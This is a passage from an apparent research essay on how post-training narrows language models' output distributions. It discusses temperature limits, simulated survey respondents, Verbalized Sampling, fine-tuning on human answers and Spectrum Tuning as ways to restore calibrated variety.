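Most of the increase remains at $\alpha = 1$, so that part comes from the weights, not the template. The error also grows gradually, with no sudden switch between behaviours. Setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original distribution, but only someone with the base model can do this.

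### Gaps too wide for any temperature

On some of these targets, no practical temperature would help. For the 70/30 target, GPT-4o's logit for A exceeded its logit for B by 14.75. To turn a logit gap of $g$ into a 70/30 split, the temperature must be

$$T = \frac{g}{\log(0.7/0.3)},$$

which is about 17 here, while OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. On a target with three options, the gap of 3.75 would need a temperature of about 7. On a target split evenly between two options, the gap was 9.21, and no finite temperature can turn an unequal pair of logits into an even split.

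A temperature of 2.5 couldn't repair all of these, but that doesn't contradict Kadavath and colleagues, who used different models and asked questions with right answers. GPT-4o may fail partly because it treats a request for a random sample as a question with a right answer. Its logit gap between A and B was 6.5 when the prompt didn't state a target, and more than doubled when the prompt gave A a 70% chance, as one would expect from an assistant that always gives its best guess. Giving a best guess can't explain the preference for 42, since no number is a better guess than another.

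### Simulated survey respondents

Opinion surveys are a harder test because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, ask for that person's answer, and pool the answers over many descriptions. Jang and colleagues did this for 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, using 100 descriptions that each gave a person's race, sex, age, education, income and party.

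They also ran 100 person-question pairs 50 times each. GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 of the pairs, and one answer more than 90% of the time for 80 of them. Many real people fit each description, and they wouldn't all agree, so a good simulation should vary its answer from call to call.

The pooled answers had an average error of 0.46 against the real survey results, and matching the simulated people to each question's actual respondents didn't reduce it (0.48). When Jang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o, in one call, what share of the public would choose each option, the error was 0.22. GPT-4o evidently has some knowledge of public opinion that its simulated respondents don't reproduce, though 0.22 is still a large error.

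Varying the prompt recovered some of this knowledge. Changing the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the description from call to call reduced the pooled error to 0.36. Random changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. In two open models, varying the order, wording and position also brought the pooled answers closer to the distribution the model itself described. For Qwen3-8B, the distance fell from 0.51 to 0.29. Cox and colleagues' paraphrases similarly recovered some of Llama 2-Chat's hidden uncertainty.

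The problem is much milder in some assistants than in others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 all 200 times it was asked for a number from 1 to 100, whereas GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time. GPT-5.4 still had an average error of about 0.29 on the stated targets.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling applies the same idea to open-ended tasks. For example, the prompt asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities instead of a single joke. Zhang and colleagues, who also traced sharpening to raters' taste for typical text, developed the method and found that in creative writing it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety. More capable models tended to gain more. On the Pew questions, Jang and colleagues found that the method had an error of 0.23, about the same as their own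 request for a distribution.

The variety may not come from the stated probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers in one response. On simple questions with up to 50 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 90% of the possible answers with the plain request and 69% with Verbalized Sampling. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89% and 79%. With up to 1,000 answers allowed, coverage under the two prompts differed by at most about two points for both models.

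A model that writes several answers in one response has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them. This makes its answers more varied whether or not the network has kept the base model's distribution, so greater variety alone isn't evidence that that distribution has been recovered.

Different models also describe different distributions. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked open-weight models for a traveller's probabilities of flying to each of 300 American airports. Each model's highest-probability destinations settled after a few calls. But Llama models of different sizes agreed on the top five less than 13% of the time, and switching between sizes changed the distribution more than changing the traveller or other prompt details did. Models from the same family would probably agree more if they accurately described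 patterns in the pretraining text.

### Training on varied answers

Further training can restore variety more directly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For a distribution $p$, this is $C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$. A 70/30 split gives 0.58 and an 84/16 split gives 0.73. The paper divides the model's figure by the figure for people, so the ratio is above 1 when the model's answers vary less than people's and below 1 when they vary more.

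One study tested four small post-trained models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while Qwen3.5-2B was closer to the human level. After LoRA fine-tuning on more than roughly 3,000 examples of real respondents' answers, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey.

Fine-tuning on too few examples could make matters worse. Early in fine-tuning on one American survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 before it recovered. Random fitting error tends to reduce variety even when it is unbiased. Suppose the true split is 70/30, and two training runs on small samples learn 80/20 and 60/40. The average of the two splits is correct, but the chance that two answers from the same model match is 0.68 in the first run and 0.52 in the second. These average 0.60, compared with 0.58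 for the true split. Skobelev and colleagues show that bias can outweigh this effect, so a small dataset can also leave a model too varied.

With enough data, the error has to shrink. If $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ the model's, they prove that

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The KL divergence here is the model's log loss minus the lowest possible loss, in nats. If the difference is 0.01, the chance of a match can be off by at most 0.1. SFT minimises log loss, so if it succeeds, it brings the model's variety closer to that of the data.

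Post-trained models may not always be too narrow. Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of model-generated programs with that of people's passing solutions to programming problems. Before fine-tuning, programs from both Gemma models were less varied than the human ones, while programs from both Qwen models were more varied. Fine-tuning moved all four models towards the human level. Some of the extra variety may be mistakes, because the comparison included any generated program that Python could parse, even if it was wrong.

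This fine-tuning doesn't necessarily recover the base model's distribution, because the human answers add new information. A matching level of variety doesn't guarantee the right distribution either, since two randomly chosen answers are as likely to match under a 70/30 split as under a 30/70 split. But one survey alone involved 18,270 combinations of question and demographic group, so 3,000 examples can't have taught the models each case separately. The models must have generalised, probably relying partly on what they already knew about these groups.

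Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tried to avoid the loss instead of reversing it. They collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, such as individual people's opinions or draws from a random distribution. They trained base models on some and kept the rest for testing. Each training example gives a description and then several outputs from the same source in random order. The model predicts each output from the description and the outputs before it, using ordinary log loss. It does well on the first output by covering the whole range of answers, and on later ones by adjusting to the particular source.

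One of their tests asks a model to predict a person's answers to the World Values Survey from that person's earlier answers. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B:

| Version | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.1% | 1.50 |
| Google's assistant | 40.4% | 4.10 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 42.6% | 1.36 |

The assistant's top choice was right almost as often as the base model's, but its log loss was far higher. If the losses are in nats, the assistant gave the person's real answer a typical probability of under 2%, compared with 22% for the base model. Most of the damage was therefore to the probabilities, not the top choice. The model trained with Spectrum Tuning had a lower loss than its base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, and the best calibration of the three versions in 9. Post-training evidently doesn't have to harm calibration, although this kind of training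 doesn't produce a chat assistant.

### An intact predictor or a knowledgeable character?

The network may still compute something close to the base model's distribution and then convert it into output probabilities by a different rule. On this view the predictor has changed, because the rule is part of it, but the knowledge it uses has not. The single temperature of 2.5 is the most direct evidence for this view. The per-token temperatures and Gemma's nearly unchanged accuracy also fit, though they suggest a more complicated rule. But a temperature can't explain why Li and colleagues' assistants ranked more wrong words above the right one than their base models did. Fine-tuning those assistants on ordinary text also didn't fully repair them.

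The other possibility is that the Assistant is a knowledgeable character who can describe a distribution that the predictor no longer samples from. A demographer who knows that 30% of a town votes Conservative doesn't vote Conservative 30% of the time. On this view, the Assistant reports "30%" as a fact, and a predictor with a very narrow output distribution can produce that answer with near certainty. The base version of Llama 3.1 could also write lists that roughly matched a stated distribution, with errors between 0.01 and 0.17, so post-training didn't create this ability.

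For exam questions, the idea that training changed the output rule has better support, because rescaling the probabilities often restores much of the calibration without asking the Assistant anything. The survey results fit the idea of a knowledgeable character at least as well as they fit a changed output rule. GPT-4o may have learned what Americans think from articles about polls. If so, its accurate descriptions don't show whether the network could still simulate individual Americans in the right proportions.

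Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by using questions on which the base model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose the base model gives one answer 60% of the time when simulating members of the public, but 75% of the public actually chooses it. If the assistant describes the split as 60/40, it is probably drawing on the base model's distribution. If it describes the split as 75/25, it is more likely to be reporting a fact it learned separately. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's descriptions with the real survey results, but they had no access to its base model.
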